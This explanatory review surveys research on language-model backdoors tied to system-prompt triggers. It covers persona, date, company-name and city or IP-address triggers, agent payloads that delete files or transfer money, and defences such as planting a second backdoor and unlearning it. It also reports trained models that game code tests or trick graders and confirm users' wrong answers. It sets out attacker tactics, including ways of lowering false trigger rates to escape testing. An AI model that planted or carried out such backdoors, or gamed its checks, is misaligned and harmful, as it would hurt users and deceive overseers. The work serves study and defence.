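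The researchers then asked general questions unrelated to finance, so a bad answer was a sign of broad misalignment and not just memorised advice. They tested each version under its own trigger and five other conditions: no system prompt, a generic assistant prompt and three personas.

| Trigger in the system message | Misaligned with the trigger | Misaligned under other prompts | Narrowness (points) |
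|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 11.4 |
| Date (4 July 2031) | 60.8% | 40.3% | 20.5 |
| Rare persona (homunculus) | 67.0% | 27.7% | 39.3 |
| Session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 8.3 |

All four backdoors leaked, meaning the models sometimes misbehaved without the trigger. Removing the session number from the prompt reduced misbehaviour by only about a seventh, so anyone who tried that model with an ordinary prompt would soon have noticed something wrong. The persona backdoor leaked least, even though three of its five comparison prompts were also personas and so resembled the trigger more than they resembled a code or a date.

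The persona's lead is large, but the gap between the code and the number is too small to rank them, since the paper reports one result per trigger and no margin of error. The experiment covers only one small model, trained with LoRA adapters on one harmful dataset, and one example of each kind of trigger. A common persona such as a tutor might leak more than a homunculus. The researchers also didn't test inputs that nearly match a trigger, so it isn't known whether 3 July 2031 would also have activated the payload.

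### Why the payload leaked

Every training conversation contained the trigger, so the data fits the rules "give bad advice" and "give bad advice when the trigger is present" equally well. Betley's bird examples were similarly ambiguous, and the model learned the broader rule there too. Hubinger's team avoided this ambiguity in their coding models by including prompts that stated the year 2023.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, used a simpler contrast. They trained models on 500 requests with a trigger such as "SUDO" in front and a malicious reply, and on the same 500 requests with no trigger and a normal reply. The models then showed the malicious trait far more often with the trigger, and at close to the ordinary rate without it.

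However, a backdoor can be narrow without such contrast. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three open models only on harmful examples, each with an instruction in the user's message to answer between a start tag and an end tag. After training on bad medical advice, Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers to 13.0% of general questions with the instruction and 0.2% without it. After training on risky financial advice, the rates were 21.25% and 13.75%.

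The same base model leaked in both Saxena's and Zhao's experiments when the subject was finance, so the subject may explain the leak better than the triggers do. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are so common in general knowledge that a model can't easily keep bad financial advice separate. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the finance figures may be rough. They are all multiples of 1.25%, as they would be if each came from 80 replies. If so, the Llama comparison is 17 misaligned replies against 11.

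Zhao's random code worked poorly as a trigger, whereas in BackdoorAlign random tokens made a better secret prompt than meaningful text. This may be because BackdoorAlign's training data included many examples without the secret prompt, which gave the model a contrast to learn from, and because its secret prompt was much longer than Zhao's code.

### A default persona under every other persona

All four versions of Zhao's model had the same training conversations, so the data can't explain why the persona leaked less than the others. Zhao and colleagues propose a possible explanation called the persona hierarchy model. A chat model's default persona is the helpful assistant it plays unless a system prompt assigns it another role. According to the theory, this default persona still influences the model's replies under every system prompt, and a prompt that assigns a character adds a local persona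 on top. If the training prompt keeps the model close to its default persona, fine-tuning changes that shared persona and the new behaviour appears under every system prompt. If the training prompt takes the model far from the default, fine-tuning mostly changes the local persona.

A code or a session number gives the model no character to play, so training it on bad advice with either trigger would mostly change the ordinary assistant. A homunculus is much less like an assistant. This explanation fits the results, but Zhao and colleagues haven't tested it on the backdoors themselves, because they don't report how far each of the four triggers moved the model from its default.

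The theory builds on earlier work on how chat models acquire a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns during its initial training to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for these characters in the activations of three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, asked 240 questions in each role, and averaged the activations over the replies that were sufficiently in character.

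The main direction in which the roles differed ran from ghosts, bards and other theatrical or fantastical characters to reviewers, analysts and consultants. The models' default assistant replies fell very close to the consultants' end. A homunculus would presumably fall nearer the ghosts. When the researchers pushed the models' activations away from the consultants' end, the models became more willing to take on other identities.

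### Measuring the distance from the default

A persona vector represents a character trait as a direction in a model's activations. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, give the usual method, which Lambert also describes. Researchers ask the model the same questions under two system prompts, one that asks for the trait, such as evil, and one that asks for a helpful assistant. Let h₊(q) and h₋(q) be the average activations at one layer over the two replies to question q. Then

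persona vector = average of h₊(q) − average of h₋(q)

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Developers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie in that direction.

Zhao and colleagues use a simpler version with no subtraction. They place 10,000 pieces of web text after a system prompt s and average the activations at the last token before the reply. If μ(s) is this average and μ(default) is the same average without an added system prompt, then

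distance(s) = 1 − cos(μ(s), μ(default))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a distance of zero means that the system prompt did not change the direction of the average. The researchers take the mean distance over several middle layers, where they expect to find abstract features such as a persona.

To test whether distance predicts narrowness, they taught models four behaviours: mentioning goblins, shortening their mathematical reasoning, confirming users' wrong answers, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately on each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 models.

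The further a prompt was from the default before fine-tuning, the narrower the behaviour tended to be afterwards. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, which correspond to about half and about a third of the variation in narrowness. The rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.47. Zhao and colleagues say that distance can help predict which of several prompts will confine a behaviour best, but not how far the behaviour will spread.

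The apparent effect of distance from the default persona may also reflect a more general one. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that a model can tie a behaviour to any fixed text in its training prompts and then show it less under prompts that differ from that text. A homunculus prompt is far from the default persona, but it also differs from most prompts a tester would try. The evidence is also mixed. In one experiment, an irrelevant persona, a chess player, partly confined the broad misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice. In another, which taught models to write in Spanish and in capitals, irrelevant prompts made the habits spread further.

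#### Moving a prompt closer to the default

Correlation can't show that distance causes narrowness, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance. They trained a model to respond to web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. This reduced the distance between the prompt and the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then taught the model new behaviours under the same prompt and compared it with models that had skipped the first stage. As a control, they gave another model a first stage that aligned two unrelated personas, Echo and Amnesiac, with each other.

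| First stage | Distance of the mentor prompt | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, confirming wrong answers | Narrowness, gaming code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor aligned with the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Echo aligned with Amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Bringing the prompt closer to the default made all three behaviours spread more, as the theory predicts. But the goblin habit stayed quite narrow even when the distance between the two had almost disappeared. The control also made the model confirm wrong answers more widely, though it hardly changed the distance, so extra training of any kind may account for part of that effect.

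### Which tokens carry the behaviour

Zhao and colleagues also used activation patching to find which parts of the prompt a learned behaviour depends on. They gave the fine-tuned model a prompt and, at a single layer, replaced its activations for chosen tokens with those the original model computed for the same prompt. If the behaviour became rarer, those tokens had helped to produce it.

They patched either the system prompt together with the marker that opens the user's turn, or the assistant header, the short marker the chat template places just before the reply. Patching the system prompt tended to remove more of a behaviour that had stayed with its training prompt, while patching the assistant header tended to remove more of one that had spread to other prompts. For example, a Qwen model that learned to game code tests under "You are a helpful assistant" did so 72% of the time, and patching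 its assistant header at one layer reduced this to 46%.

The difference makes sense because the assistant header appears in every conversation, so a behaviour that depends on it can appear under any system prompt. A behaviour that depends on the system prompt's tokens needs that prompt or a similar one. The researchers ran this comparison for goblins and gamed tests but not for the four backdoors, so it is a guess that the homunculus backdoor depends more on the system prompt than the others do.

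### A penalty for changing the default persona

If a behaviour spreads because training changes the default persona, then protecting that persona should confine it. Zhao and colleagues call their method for doing this persona-preserving regularization. It adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = task loss + average over x of D_KL(P₀(· | default, x) ‖ P(· | default, x))

P₀ is the original model's probability distribution over replies to a message x with no added system prompt, and P is the same distribution for the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The task loss trains the model to give bad advice when the trigger is present, while the penalty discourages changes to its behavior without a system prompt.

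With the penalty, the same four triggers gave these results:

| Trigger | Misaligned with the trigger | Misaligned under other prompts | Narrowness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 61.3% | 4.6% | 56.7 |
| Date | 59.5% | 2.1% | 57.4 |
| Rare persona | 61.1% | 2.4% | 58.7 |
| Session number | 68.8% | 3.3% | 65.5 |

The payload appeared about as often as before when the trigger was present, but it nearly disappeared when the trigger was absent. The penalty applied only to the default prompt, yet it also reduced misalignment under the comparison personas, which supports the idea that the default persona influences the others. The kind of trigger now made little difference. The session number, which had previously leaked most, had the highest narrowness.

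Kaczér and colleagues tried a similar penalty but applied it to the harmful training conversations. It reduced broad misalignment but also stopped the models from learning the narrow bad behaviour, because the penalty worked against the task on the same prompts. Zhao's penalty avoids this conflict by acting on a different prompt from the one that teaches the behaviour.

The penalty doesn't always confine a behaviour so well. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama to game code tests under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty reduced the rate of gaming under other prompts from 87.1% to 24.5%, which is still high.

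#### What an attacker gains

The penalty helps someone planting a backdoor by lowering the false trigger rate. Suppose testers ask the homunculus model ten questions without the trigger, and each answer is independent. At a false trigger rate of 27.7%, the chance of at least one misaligned answer is 1 − 0.723¹⁰, or 96%. At 2.4%, it is 22%. Even at the lower rate, testers who ask 100 questions would have a 91% chance of seeing a misaligned answer, so the backdoor is harder to notice but not well hidden from a thorough test.

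An attacker who uses the penalty also has less need for an unusual persona, since a number or a date works about as well. Those details look more natural in a business's system prompt than an instruction to play a homunculus. But the attacker must control the training process, because someone who can only slip examples into another developer's data can't change the loss. Such an outsider might get nearly the same effect by adding ordinary replies written by the original model. Zhao and colleagues found that training on such replies confined the goblin and test-gaming behaviors about as well as the penalty did, though they didn't test this on the backdoors.

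They also didn't put any of the four backdoors through safety training. The penalty might make a backdoor more persistent, because safety training has little to correct when the payload rarely appears without its trigger, but no experiment has tested this.

#### What a developer gains

A developer may want a behaviour in one setting only, such as crude language from a character in a game, and could use the same penalty to keep it there. In reinforcement learning, the penalty can also prevent an unwanted behaviour almost entirely. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a flawed grader that the model could trick into accepting wrong solutions. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model tricked the grader in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under each of the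 four prompts tested. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% before training to 44.2% with the penalty, close to the 45.4% from ordinary reinforcement learning.

The trick disappeared even under the training prompt, whereas the bad financial advice had remained under its trigger. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the model less likely to try the trick, so reinforcement learning has few chances to reward it, while the model is fine-tuned directly on examples of the bad advice.

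After supervised fine-tuning, a behaviour confined to a trigger is still in the weights. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tied harmful behaviour to a new token that users can't type, then removed the token before deployment. They concluded that this hides the behaviour without deleting it. Using full access to the weights to search for prompts, they recovered part of the behaviour in two of three models.

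### The goblins in ChatGPT

A habit learned under one persona has also spread in a deployed product, without an attacker. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's odd habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to an optional personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt told the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor. During reinforcement learning, the reward for this personality tended to be higher for replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other replies to the same problem. OpenAI found this preference in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

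The Nerdy persona accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The habit was strongly tied to the persona, but a third of the mentions came from conversations without it.

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. The absolute rates could still have been very different. If mentions rose from 1% to 10% of Nerdy replies and from 0.01% to 0.1% of the others, both would have grown tenfold, but the habit would still be narrow by Zhao's measure. OpenAI's account doesn't give the absolute rates needed to check this.

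OpenAI suspects that later training spread the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own replies as fine-tuning examples, and a search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI doesn't say whether these examples still had the Nerdy prompt attached. If they didn't, they would have taught the habit directly to the default persona.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest how repeated training could have this effect. Their "playful mentor" prompt is the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and a single round of goblin training under it produced a narrow habit. In another experiment, they trained a model to mention goblins under its default persona, with no system prompt, then trained it again under a persona or another system prompt. The second round strengthened the habit even under prompts it didn't use, where the rate of goblin mentions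 rose from 46.4% after the first round to 68.0% after both. The second round alone produced a rate of only 0.4% under those prompts.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures such as goblins and gremlins, and filtered them out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the system prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins" and makes an exception when the creatures are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

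## Company and product names as triggers

An attacker who wants to harm one company could use its name as the trigger, because the company's products are likely to include it in their system prompts. As of October 2026, no published work appears to have used a real company's name in the system prompt as a backdoor trigger. The evidence comes from related cases, in which the name appeared elsewhere in the input, belonged to an invented product, or affected a model for reasons nobody has established.

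*BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes a backdoor whose trigger contains a real company's name. The researchers put the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the instruction, not in a system prompt, and trained Llama 2 and Mistral chat models to respond to it with payloads such as a refusal or a slanted answer. The phrase works as a fixed string and doesn't identify the company using the model. Another attack in the benchmark adds one of three triggers, chosen at random, to each poisoned instruction: this phrase, the nonsense word "BadMagic" or a line giving the year as 2024.

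### Code completion for one project

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in code completion models, which suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. The backdoors were meant to affect only one target's code. These models read only the text above the cursor, so a notice at the top of a file affects every suggestion below it, much as a system prompt affects a whole conversation. The text at the top of a file often identifies a company, a developer or a repository (a project's files). The researchers give Google's copyright notice as an example, but their experiments targeted open-source repositories.

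The payload was an insecure suggestion where the programmer has to make a security decision. One was ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext and so reveals patterns in the original. The poisoned files paired the target's identifying text with the insecure option, while similar files without that text had a secure one. The training data for Zhao's four backdoors lacked this kind of contrast.

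One target was NetEase, a tool for downloading music, whose files all begin with a comment containing the repository's name. At the first encryption choice in the code, a model based on GPT-2 gave ECB a probability of 3.8% before the attack and 100% after it. For Remi, a library for building web interfaces, the identifying text was the line of code that loads the library by name. The attack raised the probability of SSLv3, an outdated and insecure protocol, from 6.0% to 98.2% in Remi's files. In files from other projects, the probability fell from 12.4% to 0.7%, though the researchers had only four such files to test.

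A larger experiment covered ten repositories and two kinds of attacker. One fine-tunes the finished model directly, while the other can only add files to the public code that the developer will use for training. The table shows how often the GPT-2 model's top suggestion was the insecure option:

| Insecure option | Attacker fine-tunes the model: target | Attacker fine-tunes the model: other files | Attacker adds public files: target | Attacker adds public files: other files |
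|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 73.6% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| SSLv3 protocol | 69.6% | 0.8% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Weak password protection | 71.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 25.4% |

All these rates were below 4% before the attacks. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can therefore confine the payload to the target almost completely. The outsider's backdoor often affected other files too, and for weak password protection the rate was only about 12 points higher in the target than in other files. This may be partly because each of the outsider's models had backdoors for several repositories at once. An outsider who targeted one company this way would also affect many others, any of which might notice the problem.

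In a third case study, the files' identifying feature was an empty comment below the line specifying the text encoding, so the trigger didn't have to be a name. The models may have treated names the same way, as text that happened to predict the insecure option, without linking them to an organisation. Schuster and colleagues took the identifying text from the same files they used for testing. A real attacker would have to assume that the target's future files will contain it too.

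Fine-pruning, which deletes mostly inactive parts of the network and then fine-tunes the model on trusted data, removed some of these backdoors. In the GPT-2 model, it reduced the ECB rate in target files from 73.6% to zero. It worked less well on Pythia, a second completion system, where the SSLv3 rate fell only from 58.2% to 33.7%. It also made completions less accurate, by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia.

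When a trigger identifies a company, that company can look for the attack. Schuster and colleagues expect that a defender could find the poisoned files by searching the training data for text characteristic of a likely target. A company with access to the data could search for its own name, but no one could search centrally for every possible target. A search would also find nothing if the attacker had fine-tuned the model privately.

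### Names learned from descriptions

In the code completion attacks, the training data contained examples of the payload. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could link a name to a behaviour it had only read about. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA models on statements about seven invented chatbots, each with its own task. Some statements described a chatbot called Pangolin that answers in German, but the training data contained no examples of it doing so.

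The researchers taught these associations to study what models can infer, and they used two tests. In the one-step test, the prompt contains the chatbot's name and a question in English, and the model has to recall what that chatbot does and do it. In the two-step test, the prompt replaces the name with another description, such as the assistant made by Latent, an invented company. The model must then combine two facts:

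1. Latent makes Pangolin.
2. Pangolin answers in German.

No training document mentioned both Latent and German. The models were base models, which continue a text, so neither test used a system prompt. The standard prompt for the one-step test introduced the question with a sentence that began "Pangolin is given the input".

When each description had a single wording, repeated 300 times, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% on the one-step test. An untrained model scored 2%, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. Replacing the repeats with 300 paraphrases raised the score to 17%. Also adding worked examples for three other chatbots raised it to 37%, while the smallest GPT-3 model reached 14% or less.

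These averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Under the standard prompt, the largest model always succeeded at repeating a stock phrase. It succeeded about 70% of the time at giving a word's opposite and about 60% of the time at giving a country's telephone code, but never at answering in German.

The two-step test was much harder, and the best average score was 9%, from a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters. Most scores were close to zero, but the GPT-3 models performed the German task correctly on most questions under one prompt. The models could therefore link a company to its product's behaviour, but this depended heavily on the wording. These models are old and weak by current standards, and the one-step scores rose with model size, so a modern model might well do better.

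The results suggest that an attacker could target a product without writing any examples of the payload. The attacker could publish many differently worded statements about how the product behaves, and a system prompt that gave the model the product's name might then activate that behaviour. Berglund and colleagues found that the effect weakened only modestly when ordinary web text made up 80% of the fine-tuning data. But an outsider's statements would make up far less than 20% of a real training set, and the experiments don't show whether the effect would persist at such a small share.

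The researchers also tested what happens when later training rewards the described behaviour. They asked models to review films as Pangolin, and gave a small reward for a positive review and a much larger one for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. A model previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon answered in German 88% of the time. A model without that training never learned to get the larger reward. The German responses remained largely tied to the Pangolin name. They also became more common when the prompt named other chatbots, but the increase was about a tenth as large for one and smaller still for another.

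In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues used descriptions to link a behaviour to a fictitious evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models. They first trained a model on documents about itself. According to these documents, the model writes type hints during tests but not in ordinary use, and the evaluator's name in a prompt signals a test. Type hints are notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds, so the payload was harmless. The researchers then trained the model to write them in settings that looked like tests. After this training, the model wrote type hints more often in response to test-like prompts than to prompts that suggested ordinary use.

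### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive names

The evidence from a released model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) and mostly concerns places and groups, not companies. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned certain subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government. The testers ran the published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the results.

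Each system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Most then named a customer, a location or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. These details were irrelevant to the 50 coding tasks. The testers ran every task five times under each of 121 system prompts, which gave 30,250 replies per model. Another language model judged how secure the code was. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's scores for 85 of the replies.

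With no added details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's replies contained vulnerable code. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

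Earlier press coverage of the tests gave different figures. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* puts the baseline at about 23%. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives 42.1% for projects linked to the Islamic State. CrowdStrike's report includes neither figure and doesn't explain why the baseline changed.

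The system prompts also named eleven real companies, including CrowdStrike itself. This is the closest thing to a published test of real company names in the system prompt, but the report gives no separate results for the companies. It links only political names to less secure code.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, it planned the task in detail in its reasoning but then gave only a short refusal. CrowdStrike concludes that this behaviour must be in the weights, since there was no outside filter. Refusing to help a banned group could easily result from training on political restrictions. Less secure code is harder to explain, because those restrictions would not require it.

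#### Why this is not evidence of a planted backdoor

CrowdStrike does not claim to know the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that the effect may be a case of emergent misalignment. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its models to comply. That training may have led the model to associate names such as Falun Gong with negative traits, which may then have affected its code. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has tested it by comparing the model before and after such training.

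The size of the effect also gives little reason to suspect a deliberate attack. If the reference to an industrial control system in Tibet were a trigger, the attack success rate would be 27.2% and the false trigger rate 19%. Schuster's planted ECB backdoor had rates of 73.6% and 0.3%. A small effect doesn't rule out a planted backdoor, since an attacker might accept a weak payload to avoid notice, but ordinary side effects of training could also produce it.

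The Tibet figure is weak evidence that the word "Tibet" matters at all. The baseline prompt mentioned neither Tibet nor an industrial control system, so either detail could have caused the increase. A better comparison would keep the industrial control system and remove only the location, but the report doesn't give a rate for that prompt.

Chance could also explain this gap. Fifty tasks with five replies each give 250 replies, so a rate of 27.2% means 68 vulnerable replies, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 replies, chance would produce a gap of this size in roughly 3% of comparisons, or three or four times in 120. Chance explains the wider pattern less well, because CrowdStrike found significant effects for three related subjects.

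A user of the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz, reports that a group tried several approaches and could not reproduce CrowdStrike's result. The group had no background in security, and CrowdStrike's report left out many details of the experiment, so the failure doesn't refute the finding. However, no independent test has confirmed it.

### A backdoor limited to one system prompt

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), by the blogger Shrivu Shankar, describes the demonstration that comes closest to an attack through the system prompt itself. Shankar built BadSeek, an altered version of the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Only its first layer differs from the original. He paired ordinary system prompts with versions that contained an extra, malicious instruction, then trained the first layer so that its output for the ordinary prompt matched the original layer's output for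 the malicious one. The later layers are unchanged, so they respond as if the operator had written the malicious instruction.

The BadSeek model adds a script from Shankar's own web domain to the web pages it writes. The domain name is part of this payload, not the trigger, and the backdoor doesn't depend on who the operator is. A second version checks emails for fraud and classifies any message from his domain as safe, even if it is malicious. Here the domain name is a trigger, but it appears in the email being checked. Shankar planted both backdoors deliberately and shows examples of their behaviour, but he gives no attack success rate or false trigger rate.

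He considers whether developers could find such a backdoor by running large numbers of test prompts and looking for malicious output. He says an attacker could "trivially" train the model to show the payload only under one specific system prompt, so that it would behave normally until someone used it in the intended product. He did not build this version. He also describes a possible future attack in which an intelligence agency plants such a backdoor in a popular open model to sabotage a foreign facility.

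The idea is plausible because his method trains directly on system prompts, and the training could include other prompts that should leave the first layer's output unchanged. But limiting the payload to one prompt may be harder than "trivially" suggests. Zhao's and Yan's backdoors often activated without their exact triggers until the researchers changed the training.

A backdoor triggered by a company's name might also activate on a related name, such as that of a subsidiary or competitor. Models also don't always distinguish the operator's text from the user's, so a backdoor meant for a bank's own assistant might activate in another company's product when a customer mentions the bank.

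## A user's city or network address in an agent's system prompt

Unlike a company's name, some details in a system prompt change from user to user because software fills them in when a conversation starts. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by two such details, the user's city and the user's IP address (the number that identifies a device on a network). When the system prompt contained the chosen value, the model took an action the user had not requested, such as deleting a file or transferring money.

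The model, Qwen3-8B, worked as an agent that could call software tools as well as write text. The researchers tested it on AgentDyn, a suite of simulated tasks in daily life, banking and office work. After each task, a program checks whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it carried out the payload. The system prompt names an invented employee, Emma Johnson, and gives her location and IP address. It also instructs the agent to complete every task without asking for confirmation, so nobody has a chance to stop the payload.

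### Which triggers are in the system prompt

The study used four kinds of trigger, but only two of them are in the system prompt:

| Kind of trigger | Position | Values |
|---|---|---|
| City | System prompt | Reykjavik, Miaoli, Montebello |
| IP address | System prompt | Any address that begins with 172.29 |
| Language | User's message | French, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic |
| Register | User's message | Formal, bureaucratic wording |

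For the language and register triggers, the researchers rewrote the user's request and left harmless values in the system prompt. Most of the study's totals combine all four kinds of trigger, so they describe backdoors in agents generally, not just those triggered by the system prompt.

The IP trigger covers 65,536 addresses in a block reserved for private networks, so it would match computers inside an organisation rather than a region of the public internet. But many organisations use the same private addresses, so an attacker could not use the trigger to single out one organisation.

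### Planting the backdoors

In each poisoned training example, the system prompt or the user's message contained the trigger. The agent announced that it had detected the trigger, carried out the payload and then returned to the user's task. In an equal number of clean examples, drawn from 125 variants with other cities, the agent did only what the user asked. Unlike Zhao's four backdoors, these rarely activated without their trigger. When the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights, the city and IP backdoors had attack success rates of 90% to 100% and no false triggers. Some of the tests were small, such as the banking suite, where a score of 100% for a city covers only 16 tasks.

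An address range seems harder for a model to learn as a trigger than a city. In two low-rank adaptation runs with the same settings and payload (sending out one of the user's files), the Miaoli backdoor worked in all 26 tests, but the IP backdoor worked in only 45 of 130. Another low-rank IP backdoor worked in 88% of tests but also activated on 18% of harmless addresses.

A backdoor can have a high attack success rate without being well hidden. Six of the low-rank versions had perfect attack success but completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks, while the original Qwen model completed 50% to 69%, depending on the suite. An operator would probably reject such a weak agent before its trigger appeared.

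### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

The defender in this study suspects that a model has a backdoor but knows neither its trigger nor its payload. Guessing the city is unlikely to work, as an earlier section calculated. Huang and colleagues therefore tested an indirect defence, similar to the one that *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* proposes:

1. The defender plants another backdoor, with a trigger and payload of their own choosing. This is the defensive backdoor.
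2. The defender then unlearns it by training the model on examples that contain the defensive trigger but have a normal outcome.

The defender hopes that one of these steps will also remove the original backdoor, even though neither uses its trigger.

The researchers ran 115 experiments on the first step. They excluded 13 other pairs in which the two backdoors shared a trigger or a payload, because a real defender couldn't have matched either except by luck. They then sorted the results by what happened when the original trigger appeared:

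| Outcome | What the model did when the original trigger appeared | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Carried out the original payload less than 5% of the time and mostly stopped announcing the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | Carried out the original payload at most 5% of the time but still announced the trigger at least half the time | 19 |
| Partial | Fell between the other outcomes | 10 |
| Persistent | Carried out the original payload at least half the time | 15 |
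| Not counted | The defensive backdoor failed to install | 15 |

The paper's headline figure is that the first step erases about 56% of backdoors. This counts only the 100 experiments in which the defensive backdoor installed successfully. Across all 115, the figure would be 49%. Excluding the other 15 is reasonable, because a defender can test their own backdoor and try again if it fails. But with only 100 experiments, the estimate is rough. If the experiments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 66%.

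#### What rerouting means

In these counts, a case is "rerouted" if the model still announces the trigger but no longer carries out the original payload. The term suggests more than this, namely that the original trigger now activates the defensive backdoor's payload. A user in Reykjavik, for instance, might have money transferred instead of a file deleted. The researchers found that the model carried out the defensive payload at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases.

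The researchers also found that in a few of the 56 erased cases, the model no longer announced the original trigger but still responded to it with the defensive payload. The defensive payloads in these experiments came from the same list of harmful actions as the original ones. A real defender would choose something harmless, so rerouting would do less damage.

When both triggers were of the same kind, such as two cities or two languages, the original backdoor was always erased or rerouted. Six of the eight clear takeovers also involved triggers of the same kind. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because responses to triggers of the same kind opened with the same announcement. Every city backdoor, for example, began with "Magic location detected!", so training the model to follow that phrase with a new payload could overwrite the old one.

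If that explanation is right, the pattern may not help a real defender. The researchers wrote both backdoors and gave them the same phrase, but an attacker and a defender working separately would not use the same one. The study also could not test for the pattern with IP addresses, because it had only one IP trigger and no other to pair it with.

Nothing else reliably predicted whether a backdoor would survive. Neither the type of payload nor the choice between full and low-rank fine-tuning made a consistent difference. In a small follow-up, the researchers replanted five of the most persistent backdoors using examples written by a different model. The originals had survived the first step with attack success rates of 54% to 77%, but the same step erased four of the five replanted versions. Both versions had worked perfectly before that step, so how well a backdoor works on release is a poor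 guide to how long it will last.

### What unlearning added

In the second step, the researchers used two kinds of training example. In one, the agent ignores the defensive trigger and does the user's task. In the other, it announces the trigger, declines to carry out the payload and then does the task.

Both kinds removed the defensive payload almost completely: it disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and remained in 1% to 2% of tests in the other three. The original backdoor's attack success rate also fell below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs in which the agent ignored the trigger, and in 14 of the 18 in which it announced the trigger and declined. The second method may be less effective, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. The training had little effect on ordinary tasks, where the success rate fell by about four percentage points with the first method.

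Unlearning doesn't explain every case in which the original backdoor was gone at the end, because most of these runs started with models in which the first step had already stopped that backdoor from persisting. It is also unclear how much the defensive backdoor itself contributed, since the study reports no comparison in which the same poisoned models received an equal amount of ordinary fine-tuning without a second backdoor. Part of the benefit may have come from further training alone, as ordinary fine-tuning greatly weakened the agent backdoors in a study described below.

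### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can plant several backdoors in case a defender removes one. Huang and colleagues trained models with two, three or four at once, then added a defensive backdoor as before. Across 78 combinations of an original and a defensive backdoor, the first step erased the original in only 28 (36%), compared with 56% when the model had a single backdoor. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partial, and few were fully persistent.

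Unlearning the defensive backdoor again removed most of what was left of the original backdoor, whose attack success rate fell below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

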